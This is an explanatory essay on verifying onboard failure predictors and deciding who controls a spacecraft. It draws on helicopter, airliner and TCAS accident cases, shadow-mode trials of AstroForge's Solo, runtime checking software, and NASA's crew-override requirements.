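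The same thing happened two years later. In March 2011, engineers found small particles in the gearbox of another of Bond's Super Pumas, G-REDN, and Eurocopter identified one of them as gear steel. The engineers monitored the gearbox closely for 25 flying hours, found nothing and stopped. More particles appeared 87 hours after the first. A workshop then opened the gearbox and found five damaged areas on the bearing surface of one planet gear.

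#### What a swap would have cost

Replacing G-REDL's gearbox would have been fairly cheap. Eurocopter owned the gearboxes and leased them for a fixed charge per flying hour, so an early replacement meant work and lost flights but no extra fee. The gearbox had no backup, and its failure could kill everyone on board, so the threshold for replacing it should have been far below the 10% in the earlier motor example.

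But the engineers did not believe they were accepting a small chance of disaster. Eurocopter had decided years before that damage to the bearing surface of these gears could not endanger the helicopter in the short term, so it didn't routinely send damaged gears to a laboratory. It did examine one from 2005, but overlooked cracks like those that probably destroyed G-REDL's gear. A similar gearbox failure had killed 12 people in Brunei in 1980, after metal had been found in the oil for weeks. As with the ammonia alarm on the space station, engineers had ruled out the true cause.

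Regulators changed the hardware and the checks rather than the software. The AAIB records a European directive that required the planet gear module to be inspected for metal and a modification to make the chip detector more likely to catch it. Eurocopter removed the ring of magnets. A later study for the European regulator, *Vibration health or alternative monitoring technologies* (2017), found that sensors inside a gearbox could detect early damage that sensors on the outside missed.

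AAIB's *S2/2012 EC225 LP Super Puma, G-REDW, 10 May 2012* describes a helicopter whose gearbox lubrication failed in flight after a cracked shaft stopped both oil pumps. The crew then got a clear warning that the emergency lubrication had failed too, so they ditched in the sea, and everyone survived. Investigators later found that the emergency system had been working despite the warning. The crew were still right to act on both warnings, since they couldn't check the second one over the North Sea.

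### When monitoring may replace an inspection

Although UK law required HUMS on G-REDL, the industry treated its output as advice. Engineers still had to remove and inspect the chip detector every 25 flying hours, whatever the computer showed. To drop or postpone such an inspection because the monitoring looks normal, an operator needs what regulators call a maintenance credit.

Suppose a scheduled inspection finds 70% of developing faults, a monitoring system finds 80%, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 6 faults in 100. If the operator stops the inspection, the monitoring alone misses 20. The monitoring works as well as before, but there is no longer an inspection to catch the faults it misses.

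For helicopters, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out a process for approving a credit. The applicant first has to say exactly what the credit would change and what would happen if the monitoring were wrong. The worse the consequence, the stronger the proof has to be. It has to cover everything between the sensor and the mechanic's decision, including the data card and the ground computer, because alerts can be hidden from view, as G-REDL's were.

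The applicant then has to show that the monitoring detects the fault in question. The best evidence is direct, such as tests on deliberately damaged parts, or service records in which a workshop opened the part and confirmed what the monitoring had indicated. A controlled introduction into service follows, during which the old inspections usually continue alongside the new method until the results justify dropping them. The CAA required a similar trial period for HUMS itself, covering how well it detected faults and how its thresholds would change with experience.

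A credit also applies only to particular parts and faults, so good results on a tail rotor bearing would not justify skipping the check on a planet gear. Designers can take on a comparable obligation earlier, when they rely on monitoring to guard against a failure that the design can't rule out. According to Aerossurance, the European rule on vibration monitoring, CS-29.1465, covers that case too.

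None of this is needed for a monitor that only adds work, because its misses leave things no worse than before. The same difference would apply on a spacecraft. A crew could let an unproven predictor prompt an extra look at a pump. Leaving the pump in place past its scheduled replacement because the predictor calls it healthy would require much better evidence. (Approving a system that learns from data raises further problems, which belong to the question of verification.)

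### Air Transat 236

The next case began with a warning that people believed. In August 2001, mechanics at the Canadian airline Air Transat twice found metal particles in the oil of an Airbus A330's right engine. They could not find the source, so the airline replaced the engine, much as Bond had planned to replace G-REDL's gearbox.

GPIAA's *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), the Portuguese investigators' report, explains how a cautious repair introduced a serious new fault. The replacement was built to an older standard, and the mechanics ended up with a fuel pipe and a hydraulic pipe that did not belong together and pressed against each other. On 24 August, after 67.5 hours of flight, the fuel pipe broke over the Atlantic with 306 people on board.

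#### The crew's doubts

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:38 | Fuel starts leaking at the right engine |
| 05:03 | The crew notices odd oil readings on that engine |
| 05:33 | An advisory draws attention to uneven fuel levels in the two wings |
| 05:36 | The crew opens a valve and feeds both engines from the left wing |
| 05:45 | The crew turns towards Lajes in the Azores |
| 05:54 | The crew switches to feeding both engines from the right wing |
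| 05:57 | The crew calls the airline's maintenance centre for advice |
| 06:13 | The right engine stops |
| 06:26 | The left engine stops |
| 06:45 | The aircraft lands at Lajes without power |

The first clue was an unusual combination of cold oil, high oil pressure and a low oil level. The pilots found nothing like it in their manuals and suspected the instruments. A fuel leak would explain the cold oil, because fuel cools the oil on its way to the engine and more fuel than usual was flowing. Meanwhile, the aircraft automatically moved fuel forward from a tank in the tail, which hid the growing fuel imbalance between the wings for about 25 minutes.

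When the advisory came, the captain dealt with the imbalance from memory. He didn't consider the caution about leaks in the written procedure. Soon afterwards the crew saw that they had 11 tonnes of fuel, 8.5 tonnes less than they should have had. Both pilots concluded that a computer was at fault, and they still believed this after the right engine had stopped.

The pilots doubted the fuel loss because it seemed too fast to be real, and neither had ever dealt with a fuel leak in training or in flight. The engines were running normally, the aircraft had given no other warnings, and the cabin crew had looked out at the wings and seen no fuel.

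But it was night, so the cabin crew would have been unlikely to see a leak, and the aircraft had no leak warning. In Berman and colleagues' terms, the falling fuel quantity was a cue (information not designed to attract attention) rather than an alert. Like G-REDL's normal vibration, the absence of a warning was equally likely with or without the fault. FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew* reports that the investigators wanted Airbus to add a warning for any mismatch between the fuel burnt and the fuel remaining.

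#### A test in the fuel readings

Pilots are supposed to add the fuel in the tanks to the fuel the engines have burnt and compare the sum with the amount at departure. On this flight the sum would have been more than eight tonnes short. A shortfall that large shows something is wrong, but a faulty fuel gauge would produce the same result.

The crew's action provided a better test. Before 05:36, the left wing was losing 2.6 tonnes of fuel an hour, the normal amount for one engine. After the crew opened the valve and turned off the pumps in the right wing, the left wing fed both engines and lost 18.9 tonnes an hour, although two engines need only about 5.2. Neither a faulty gauge in the right wing nor a hole in the right tank could have made the left tank empty faster. A leak at the right engine explained the fuel loss from both wings.

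The pilots were busy with a diversion and did not see it this way. They came to suspect the right tank. Between 05:36 and 05:54, the left wing lost 5.7 tonnes of fuel. The engines would have burnt about 1.6 tonnes of that, so about four tonnes drained through the open valve, enough to run one engine for an hour and a half at the rate it was burning fuel.

Advice from the ground didn't help. During the call at 05:57, the maintenance centre asked whether the leak might be in the left engine, and the captain briefly fed the engines from the left tanks again. The ground staff knew only what the crew told them over the radio, so their advice could be no better than that description, as was also the case with G-REDL.

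The captain considered the written leak procedure but rejected it because he thought it would mean descending to 20,000 feet and losing range. GPIAA suggests that he may have preferred the risk of a less likely disaster to a certain loss. If the readings were wrong, closing the valve would only have left more fuel in one wing than the other for a while. The crew could therefore have closed it without first deciding whether the computer was faulty.

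The aircraft glided the last 65 nautical miles. Nobody died, although 18 people were injured in the evacuation.

### Überlingen and the rule that followed

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, measures how quickly they are approaching and estimates when they will meet. If a collision is close, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS therefore predicts in a limited sense, less than a minute ahead and by fixed rules.

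On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late. He was working alone at two desks, and maintenance had disabled the conflict warning on his screen.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
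| 50 | TCAS announces nearby traffic in both aircraft |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev again to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending on a TCAS instruction |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

Both aircraft descended because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. They collided just below 35,000 feet, killing everyone aboard. The controller didn't know which TCAS instructions either crew had received.

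The German investigators blamed air traffic control's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the TCAS instruction. They also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules about which instruction took priority. The danger was already known because, seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb.

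International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller stops directing that aircraft until the crew says the conflict is over.

Either instruction could have worked, so the collision does not show that the machine was right and the human was wrong. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, and would have passed safely beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Pilots needed a rule about which to follow so that each crew could count on what the other would do. TCAS was the better choice because it could instruct both aircraft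 within a second and had newer measurements than the controller's radar.

TCAS was also flawed, because it kept issuing descend instructions to the Boeing while the Tupolev was descending too. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse its instructions in such cases.

### What carries over to a spacecraft

Most of the conditions that justify the TCAS rule don't apply to a forecast about a spacecraft part. At Überlingen, the crews had 36 seconds between the instruction and the collision. If a part is expected to fail in three days, the spacecraft and Earth have time to exchange messages 96 times, even at the longest delay from Mars. The part also wears so slowly that it matters little that the spacecraft's data are newer than the ground's. And no second crew's safety depends on an identical, instant response.

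TCAS also directly measures what it warns about, which is another aircraft getting closer. A failure predictor has to infer the state of a bearing from vibration or current, and that inference can go wrong in all the ways G-REDL showed. Engineers can test TCAS on huge numbers of recorded and simulated encounters, while a new spacecraft part may have no recorded failures.

The rule is a better model for dangers that resemble a collision, such as a fast leak or a fire, when people have to act before Earth could answer. Some coordination is still needed when there is plenty of time to argue about the forecast. If the crew disconnects one pump while the ground, working from older data, switches off the other, each has acted sensibly, but the spacecraft has no cooling. The crew and the ground need to agree in advance on who may send commands during a dispute.

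Helicopter maintenance is a closer match in timing and kind of evidence, but it has advantages that a spacecraft lacks. There were 82 helicopters of G-REDL's type, and older Pumas had flown with similar gearboxes for decades. G-REDL could land every few hours. It spent the evening of 25 March in a hangar with trained engineers and a replacement gearbox within reach, and the manufacturer could have examined the particle. A crew on the way to Mars would have only its own tools and the spares it had packed.

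These advantages helped less than one might expect, because Eurocopter's records of damaged gears were incomplete and workshops threw some of the gears away unexamined. Engineers can learn about failures from a fleet only if somebody opens the parts that are removed and compares them with the warnings. A spacecraft programme will have far fewer parts to learn from, so it needs to examine any suspect pump before discarding it, to find out whether the forecast was right. On a long mission, the crew may have to take the pump apart themselves.

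## How can an onboard predictor be verified before anyone relies on it?

A space agency that wants its crews to rely on an onboard predictor needs proof as strong as a helicopter operator needs for a maintenance credit. It has to support three claims:

- The software does what its designers specified.
- Its forecasts are accurate.
- Acting on the forecasts makes the mission safer.

Each claim can be true without the next. A program could correctly calculate a straight-line forecast of a motor's wear, and the forecast would still be wrong if the wear accelerated. An accurate forecast could still do harm if it led the crew to use its last spare on a motor the mission could have done without.

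Engineers usually test the first claim by comparing the program's behaviour with written requirements. This is harder for autonomous systems. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, describes the lack of clear requirements as a significant bottleneck. A clear goal such as "Warn three days before a bearing fails" doesn't specify which patterns of current and temperature should trigger a warning. A learned predictor gets those patterns from its training data. Engineers can still test narrower requirements, such as that the forecast arrives within a second, and that the predicted time to failure is never negative and never increases just because the current has risen.

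### Measuring a forecast

Testing the second claim requires comparing forecasts with real failures. In an invented example, engineers run a motor on a test stand until it fails, 20 days after the predictor's first forecast. Each forecast includes a range that is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual failure time.

| Day | Forecast of remaining life (80% range) | True remaining life | Error | Error allowed at 20% |
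|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 days (22 to 40) | 20 days | 10 days too long | 4 days |
| 5 | 19 days (14 to 25) | 15 days | 4 days too long | 3 days |
| 10 | 11 days (8 to 14) | 10 days | 1 day too long | 2 days |
| 15 | 4.5 days (3 to 6) | 5 days | 0.5 days too short | 1 day |
| 18 | 3 days (1.5 to 4.5) | 2 days | 1 day too long | 0.4 days |

#### The alpha-lambda test

The last column applies the alpha-lambda test, which checks whether the error narrows as the failure approaches. A forecast passes if:

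size of error ≤ α × true remaining life

Here α (alpha) is the tolerance, 20% in this example, and λ (lambda) is the fraction of the time between the first forecast and the failure that has passed. λ is 0 at the first forecast, 0.5 on day 10 and 1 when the motor fails.

The predictor passes on days 10 and 15 but fails on the other three. It fails on day 18 with the same one-day error that was good enough on day 10, because only two days remain before the failure. A crew that trusted that day's forecast and planned the replacement for two and a half days later would be half a day too late.

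The test penalizes overly long and overly short forecasts equally, although overly long ones are usually more dangerous. It also becomes impossibly strict as the failure approaches, allowing an error of only 12 minutes when an hour remains. Engineers should therefore look mainly at the result for the time when the crew would have to commit to a repair.

#### Warning time, false alarms and misses

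Suppose the predictor issues a warning when it expects a failure within 72 hours. In the table, it first does so on day 18, which gives two days' warning. That is enough if the crew can replace the motor in a day, but if the job takes three days, the warning is little better than a miss.

If the predictor had warned on day 10 that the motor would fail within 72 hours, the warning would count as a false alarm, even though the motor was wearing out. False-alarm and miss rates therefore mean little unless the developer also states the time window. "False-alarm rate" can also mean either the share of healthy motors that trigger a warning or the share of warnings that are false. In the earlier example with 10,000 motors, the first was 5% and the second was 73%.

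#### Calibration

A predictor is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Of the motors it gives a 30% chance of failing, about 30% should fail. When it gives an 80% range for remaining life, the true value should fall within that range about 80% of the time.

Four of the five ranges in the table do, which is 80%. But this is weak evidence, because all five forecasts concern the same motor. If the predictor had misjudged how fast that motor was wearing, all five could have been wrong together, so testing calibration requires many motors.

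Good calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful. If 2% of motors fail in any 72-hour period, a predictor that always gives every motor a 2% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a crew choose which motor to replace.

### Five faults out of five

Suppose a predictor meets five real faults and warns of all five. Its observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate could be much higher. If the true miss rate is m, and the faults are independent and typical of those the predictor will meet, the chance of catching all five is:

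(1 − m)⁵

A predictor that misses about 45% of faults still has a 5% chance of catching five in a row. Five successes alone therefore put the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate at about 45%. This limit is not the best guess of the miss rate, and good results from ground tests might justify a lower limit.

| Faults met, all of them caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
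| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A predictor that catches all ten faults in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%, and a single miss raises that limit to 39%.

Waiting for enough faults in flight is impractical. The space station has about 1.7 urgent incidents a year, so collecting 59 test cases would take about 35 years, even if the predictor could in principle forecast every incident.

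False alarms are much easier to measure than missed failures, because parts spend most of their time working normally. Six motors that run for 18 months without a failure provide about 1,100 three-day periods in which to count false alarms, but no evidence about how often the predictor misses a failure. If it gives a false alarm in 11 of those periods, its false alarm rate is about 1%, and the true figure probably lies between 0.5% and 1.8%. The range should be wider if one faulty sensor caused several of the alarms.

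In the earlier motor example, a lower catch rate did not change whether the crew should act on a warning, but it matters far more when no warning comes. If the predictor caught only 55% of 200 failures instead of 90%, it would miss 90 failures instead of 20. An uncertain miss rate is therefore mainly a problem if the crew stops checking or replacing motors because the predictor hasn't given a warning.

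### What each kind of trial can test

Real failures are rare, so developers have to combine several kinds of trial. The published examples below are trials of learned anomaly detectors and decision software on uncrewed vehicles. None of these systems forecasts when a part will fail, but a predictor would need the same kinds of trial.

#### Fault injection

Injecting simulated faults, as NASA did with Livingstone, can produce hundreds of examples, including faults too dangerous to create on a real vehicle.

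*Supervised and Unsupervised Methods for Detecting Anomalies*, by Claridge, Patterson and colleagues, describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated faults in Endurance, a proposed rover that would drive thousands of kilometres across the far side of the Moon. They ran 184 simulations, 174 of which contained faults, totalling about 40 hours of driving and other operations. To create faults, the simulator changed how fast a device heated up, how much power it drew or how quickly the battery charged. Because the engineers knew when each fault started and ended, they could label the data precisely and train a detector on it.

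The results of such a test depend on which faults the engineers inject. In one of their settings, the size of the fault follows a bell curve with an average increase of 30% and a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. About one fault in eight would change the value by less than 10% in either direction, and a detector could easily miss faults that small. If the engineers injected only large faults, the same detector would appear to have a lower miss rate.

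These simulated faults also start at a chosen moment, last for a set time and disappear, whereas a worn bearing gets worse until the motor stops. To test a forecast of remaining useful life, engineers would have to simulate faults that grow and assume how fast they do so. If the predictor used the same assumption, it would do well in the test even if real bearings wore out differently.

#### Ground test beds

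A test bed uses real equipment on Earth, so its sensor noise, wiring and delays are real too. Engineers can run parts until they fail to get the true failure times needed for the alpha-lambda test. They can also check whether the predictor runs fast enough on the flight computer.

Parts meant to last for years take too long to test at normal speed, so engineers often make them wear faster with extra heat or load. That can change how a part fails. A motor that would wear out its bearing after three years in space may instead burn out its winding after four months in a hot test chamber. Ground tests also can't reproduce some flight conditions, such as long periods of weightlessness.

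Claridge and colleagues used a test rover called ERNEST, which drove for 30 hours in the Californian desert. Its operators noted 18 problems with its movement, such as tipping over or getting a wheel stuck in soft sand. The drive was far more realistic than a simulation, but 18 problems is a small sample. A detector that found all of them could still have a true miss rate of up to about 15%, even before considering how lunar soil and gravity differ from those in California.

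#### Replayed telemetry

Engineers can also run new software on recordings from past missions or tests. This takes few resources, and the recordings may include real faults and oddities that nobody would have thought to simulate.

However, some of the labels in the recordings may be wrong. The engineers trained another detector on the ERNEST recordings, leaving out five minutes on each side of every problem in the notes and treating the rest as normal. They acknowledge that the rest may contain faults that nobody noticed, which the detector would learn to treat as normal too. The detector also flagged some events that the operators had missed, and somebody has to examine each of these before counting it as a success or a false alarm.

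Developers who already know when a part failed can keep adjusting the software until it gives an early warning on the recording of that failure. A fairer test is to freeze the software and its thresholds first, then run it on failures the developers have never seen.

If controllers replaced a suspect part early, the recording cannot show how long it would have lasted.

#### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the software runs on live data but nobody acts on its outputs. The Shuttle's engine monitoring system ran this way on its first launch. Running in shadow mode gives the best measure of false alarms, because the data, the computer and the timing are all real. It can also reveal practical problems, such as commands the software never receives.

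A shadow-mode trial may not include any faults for the software to detect. It also doesn't test the effects of acting on the forecast. During the 2015 ammonia alarm, the response may have changed the cabin pressure. Similarly, a predictor could work well in shadow mode but make errors once its recommendations start to change the spacecraft's condition.

Ethics also limit how a predictor can be tested on a crewed spacecraft. If it warned that an oxygen pump was about to fail, engineers could hardly ignore the warning to avoid disturbing the trial. They could write down their own forecast before looking at the predictor's, and then decide what to do. This would keep the comparison between the two forecasts fair, although an early repair might make it impossible to find out which was right.

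### Solo on DeepSpace-2

AstroForge, an American asteroid-mining company, plans a trial of this kind. Its software, Solo, is an AI model that monitors about 2,500 sensors for anomalies and decides what the spacecraft should do next, according to Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA*. AstroForge says in a statement quoted by Clubic that Solo relies on the company's existing flight software, which is based on physics and deterministic, meaning it always responds the same way to the same inputs.

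Solo's first flight will be on DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram spacecraft due to visit an asteroid. Solo will analyse data as they arrive and propose decisions, but engineers will keep control and the spacecraft will not carry out its proposals. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) also describes this as a shadow-mode trial.

DeepSpace-2 had not flown by mid-November 2026. AstroForge's mission page, *DeepSpace-2*, gives a launch date in the last quarter of 2026. But the spacecraft is due to share a rocket with Intuitive Machines' IM-3 Moon lander, and NASA's *Moon Base* lists that launch for early 2027. Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reports that schedule delays have added to the lander's costs.

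The delay matters because AstroForge plans to give Solo full control in 2027, on the Autonomy-1 mission. According to Clubic, the mission's spacecraft will send data to Earth but receive no instructions after it separates from its rocket. If both schedules hold, Solo will have spent less than a year in shadow mode. That could be long enough to measure its false alarms, but few real faults would probably occur in that time.

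The trial will measure how often Solo's decisions match the engineers'. When they differ, the trial may not show which decision was better, because the spacecraft will follow only the engineers' decision. Suppose Solo proposes switching off a heater, the engineers leave it on, and nothing goes wrong. Switching it off might have worked just as well, or it might have frozen a fuel line. Engineers could test both choices in a simulator, but the results would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

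The trial would be more informative if AstroForge decided in advance which results would make it postpone Autonomy-1. The stakes are lower than on a crewed mission because a mistake could destroy a spacecraft but wouldn't kill anyone. Even complete success would provide little evidence about failure forecasts, because the published descriptions of Solo cover anomalies and decisions, not remaining useful life.

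Solo would follow at least one other learned system used to look for problems near or beyond the Moon. Advanced Space (2024) announced that it had successfully tested SigmaZero, which uses a neural network to detect navigation problems, on its CAPSTONE spacecraft. SigmaZero can identify small accelerations that might push a spacecraft off course. It, too, diagnoses present problems rather than forecasting future ones.

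### Unimagined faults and repaired parts

All these trials are weakest for faults that nobody has imagined. Engineers cannot inject such a fault on purpose, and it may not be in any recording. They can partly test for this by removing one known kind of fault from the training data and checking whether the predictor still notices it. They can also ask a separate team to design faults and keep them secret from the developers. Both methods test the predictor on faults that are new to it, but people still had to think of those faults.

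A repair can also make earlier test results less relevant. Suppose a healthy motor draws a steady 1.00 ampere, and the crew replaces its current sensor with one that reads 0.10 amperes too high. A predictor that uses the last three days of data would see the current rise by 0.033 amperes a day. With a failure threshold of 1.60 amperes, the forecast would be:

(1.60 − 1.10) ÷ 0.033 = about 15 days

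The motor is fine and the predictor has passed all its tests, but the predictor has no record of the new sensor. The crew should therefore record every repair in a form the predictor can use, and treat its forecasts for that part as unproven until it has run in shadow mode again for a while.

Topcu and colleagues point out that evidence of safety applies only in its intended context, so assurance is "not once and for all". It also has to be renewed after retraining. Claridge and colleagues see a major advantage in retraining the rover's detectors during the mission, because before launch all the data must come from simulations and ground tests. They are right that without retraining, a detector would have little information about normal driving on the Moon. But retraining can also make a detector worse at recognising known faults, or cause it to classify a worn part as normal. A cautious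 team would test every new version on a fixed set of known faults before using it, and keep the previous version available.

### What current rules require

Developers of ordinary flight software follow standards that specify the evidence they must produce. Space agencies and aviation bodies have begun to write similar guidance for machine learning. The status of several of these documents in late 2026 is uncertain, so the table gives the last well-established status and its date.

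| Document | Status | Does it cover software that keeps learning in use? |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's software engineering requirements and software assurance standard | In force, versions from 2022 | Not specifically |
| NASA's fault management handbook | Draft from 2012 | No |
| European space standards body's handbook on machine learning | Published in November 2024 as guidance | Unclear |
| EASA's proposal on AI trustworthiness | Published for comment in November 2025 | No |
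| SAE and EUROCAE's joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324 | Still a draft in 2025 | No |

NASA's requirements for safety-critical software also apply to software that learned from data, but they suit conventional programs better. For example, they require tests to show that every condition in the code can affect the result by itself. This is demanding for a program with many "if" statements. But a neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, and what the network has learned is stored in the numbers it uses. A few tests could cover almost all of the code while trying hardly any of the faults the network might meet.

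NASA's fault management handbook gives advice on designing and testing the whole system for detecting and handling faults. It is useful for deciding what a predictor should be allowed to do, but it predates most of today's machine learning and has no process for approving a learned model.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which sets common standards for European space projects, wrote its handbook specifically for machine learning. The handbook is advisory, so developers have to follow it only if their contract requires it.

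EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, describes in more detail what evidence developers should provide. They would have to define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the finished model on separate data. The replaced current sensor in the example above would probably fall outside the defined conditions, so someone would at least have to consider it.

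EASA's proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them under their supervision. That would include an onboard predictor that advises a crew, but might not include one that could switch off a pump by itself. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aircraft, take a similar approach in their joint draft.

Both aviation documents assume that developers train the model beforehand and then freeze it. A frozen model can be retrained on Earth, but the new version needs fresh evidence before anyone uses it. Freezing is reasonable for airliners, which land every day and can wait for an update. It suits a Mars mission less well, because the predictor would have the least training on conditions that appear only after years in space. As a compromise, the onboard computer could train a new version but keep it in shadow mode until engineers on Earth have tested it.

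Neither aviation document applies to spacecraft, and none of the five documents sets a general false-alarm or miss rate that a failure predictor must meet. A developer could follow all of the guidance and still have evidence from only five real faults.

### Checking the predictor while it runs

Another approach is to accept that nobody can fully verify the predictor and put simpler software between it and the spacecraft. Shojaei (2026) proposes this for guidance, navigation and control in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*. The paper describes learned autonomy as "capable but hard to verify" and pairs it with a verified "runtime shield", a program that checks it during operation.

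For a failure predictor, the simpler software could check that:

- the sensor readings are recent and physically possible
- the current conditions resemble those in the training data
- the forecast has not jumped from 10 days to 40 without a repair
- any action that follows would leave enough equipment running

If a check fails, the software could mark the forecast as doubtful, return to ordinary alarm limits or block the action. Engineers can test a short list of fixed rules far more thoroughly than a neural network.

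The main objection is that the checker may miss the same faults as the predictor. If a current sensor drifts slowly, both programs may accept its readings. On STS-51-F, for example, false readings from temperature sensors passed the engine computer's plausibility check.

Suppose a predictor makes 100 wrong forecasts, 60 because of drifting sensors and 40 because of mistakes in its model. A checker that uses the same sensors might catch 90% of the model errors but none of the drift errors, so it would catch 36 of the 100. Developers who tested it only by injecting mistakes in the model would report a 90% success rate. If the checker also used a separate temperature sensor that revealed 80% of the drift errors, it would catch 84 of the 100. Giving the checker a separate measurement can therefore help much more than improving its rules.

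The checker can also reject a correct forecast. An unusual failure will often produce readings unlike the training data, so a rule that rejects forecasts made in unfamiliar conditions could suppress the warning when the crew most needs it. It would be safer to show the forecast with a note that the conditions are unfamiliar, and to block only the automatic action.

Rules about actions can limit the harm even if the checker cannot determine whether the forecast is right. For example, the software could block any command to switch off a cooling pump unless another one is running. This check requires the state of the second pump, but not a prediction of when the first will fail.

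Such rules work best when one option is clearly safe. If both pumps show signs of wear, switching one off could overload the other, but leaving both on could destroy them. A simple rule might block the right action, and someone who understands the whole situation would have to overrule it.

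## Who should decide when Earth is minutes away or silent?

When a failure predictor, its safety checks and the engineers disagree today, the final decision usually belongs to mission control, which can talk to the crew almost without delay. On the way to Mars, its answer may come too late or not at all. No crew has made that trip, so the evidence comes from NASA's rules and plans, studies of communication and autonomy, and one laboratory prototype, rather than from a learned failure predictor in use.

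### Can Earth answer in time?

The ground can settle a dispute only if its answer arrives before the crew has to act. That depends on two times:

latest time to decide = earliest plausible failure − time needed for the repair

time for an answer = 2 × one-way delay + time for analysis

McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, calculated the delay for four possible routes. On each route, the one-way delay peaks at 21 or 22 minutes, between 400 and 500 days into the mission.

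Suppose a spacecraft is 22 light-minutes from Earth when it springs an air leak. The crew has half an hour to seal off the leaking module, which takes five minutes, so they have to decide within 25. The alarm takes 22 minutes to reach the ground, and even an instant reply would arrive after 44, so the crew or the onboard AI has to deal with the leak. If the ground needed ten minutes for its analysis, it could help only when the one-way delay was 7.5 minutes or less. The ground could therefore help with such a leak early in the voyage, but later the crew would have to handle it without that help.

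If an onboard predictor expects a motor to fail in 72 hours, the crew has time to consult Earth. With the random variation in the earlier motor example, there is about a 5% chance that the motor will fail within 48 hours, so a careful crew would plan on having only 48 hours. If replacing the motor takes six hours, the crew has 42 hours to decide. An exchange with Earth that includes four hours of analysis takes 4 hours and 44 minutes, so there is time for eight. If the engineers need a full day for each analysis, there is time for only one.

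For slow failures, the time people need to think matters more than the spacecraft's distance from Earth. Ground controllers can avoid an extra exchange of messages by sending a conditional answer, such as "replace the motor if its housing is above 60°C, otherwise keep it running".

The ground's commands also reach a spacecraft that has changed since it sent the data. *Space AI* (2025), a survey, describes displays that show the state the spacecraft is expected to be in when a command arrives. That prediction could still be wrong if the crew had done something in the meantime.

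### When Earth is silent

About every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and the Sun disrupts radio signals between the two planets. McBrayer and colleagues found that every crewed mission they studied would lose contact once. The outage would last about 13 days on missions with a long stay at Mars, while the crew is there, and about 20 days on missions with a short stay, starting about two months into the journey home. Satellites at Mars couldn't relay messages then, because they would be out of contact with Earth too.

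These figures assume that signals fail when the Sun and Mars appear less than 2° apart. A higher radio frequency that works down to about 1° would shorten the average disruption at Mars from about 12 days to three. A relay spacecraft well ahead of or behind Earth in its orbit could avoid the disruption, but signals would take about five minutes longer each way. Without a relay, the crew with 42 hours to decide about a motor would still be unable to consult the ground.

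Operators of robotic missions stop sending commands while the Sun blocks the signal. NASA JPL's *Mars in a Minute: What Happens When the Sun Blocks Our Signal* explains that a partly received command could confuse a spacecraft and put it in grave danger, so operators send simple to-do lists beforehand, including regular health checks. A crew can't stand down in the same way, but it can prepare because it knows the dates years ahead. If the predictor issues a warning about a pump the day before contact ends and the ground disagrees, the crew needs to know which readings would change the engineers' minds and what to do if those readings appear.

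#### When the suspect part is the antenna

In the AE-35 dispute in *2001*, the predicted failure would have cut off contact with the ground, which was one of the parties to the dispute. That is a reason to send the ground all the relevant data immediately, before spending a day on inspections. The loss of contact also makes a failure more serious, because the crew would lose the ground's help with this problem and every later one.

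Inspecting the unit may interrupt contact, so the crew should first tell Earth when the signal will stop, when it should return and what they will do if it doesn't. Both sides also need to agree on what silence means, because controllers who hear nothing can't tell a dead antenna from an emergency on board. The crew shouldn't take silence from Earth as consent. A second antenna, even a slow one, makes the dispute much less dangerous if the crew tests it before touching the first.

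### What NASA's rules settle

NASA's *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (2024) sets out what a spacecraft has to be capable of before NASA certifies it to carry astronauts into deep space. Several of the requirements bear on a dispute with a predictor:

- The crew must be able to override high-level automation by hand, including automatic aborts and changes of configuration, unless the switch to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.
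- Functions whose loss would be catastrophic must work without help from Earth.
- People elsewhere, probably in mission control, must be able to monitor and control the spacecraft where this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort.

A predictor that can reconfigure the cooling system would probably come under the override requirement. NASA's caution is justified because, as it accepts, nobody can prove that complex software is free of hazardous behaviour, including wrong outputs. The spacecraft therefore needs a way to limit the harm.

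The rules also give software some authority. NASA's general human-rating standard requires a spacecraft to start an abort automatically during launch when it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because there is no time to ask anyone. The software can therefore act on a prediction without approval, though the prediction covers only a very short time. The crew and the ground must also be able to start an abort, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system.

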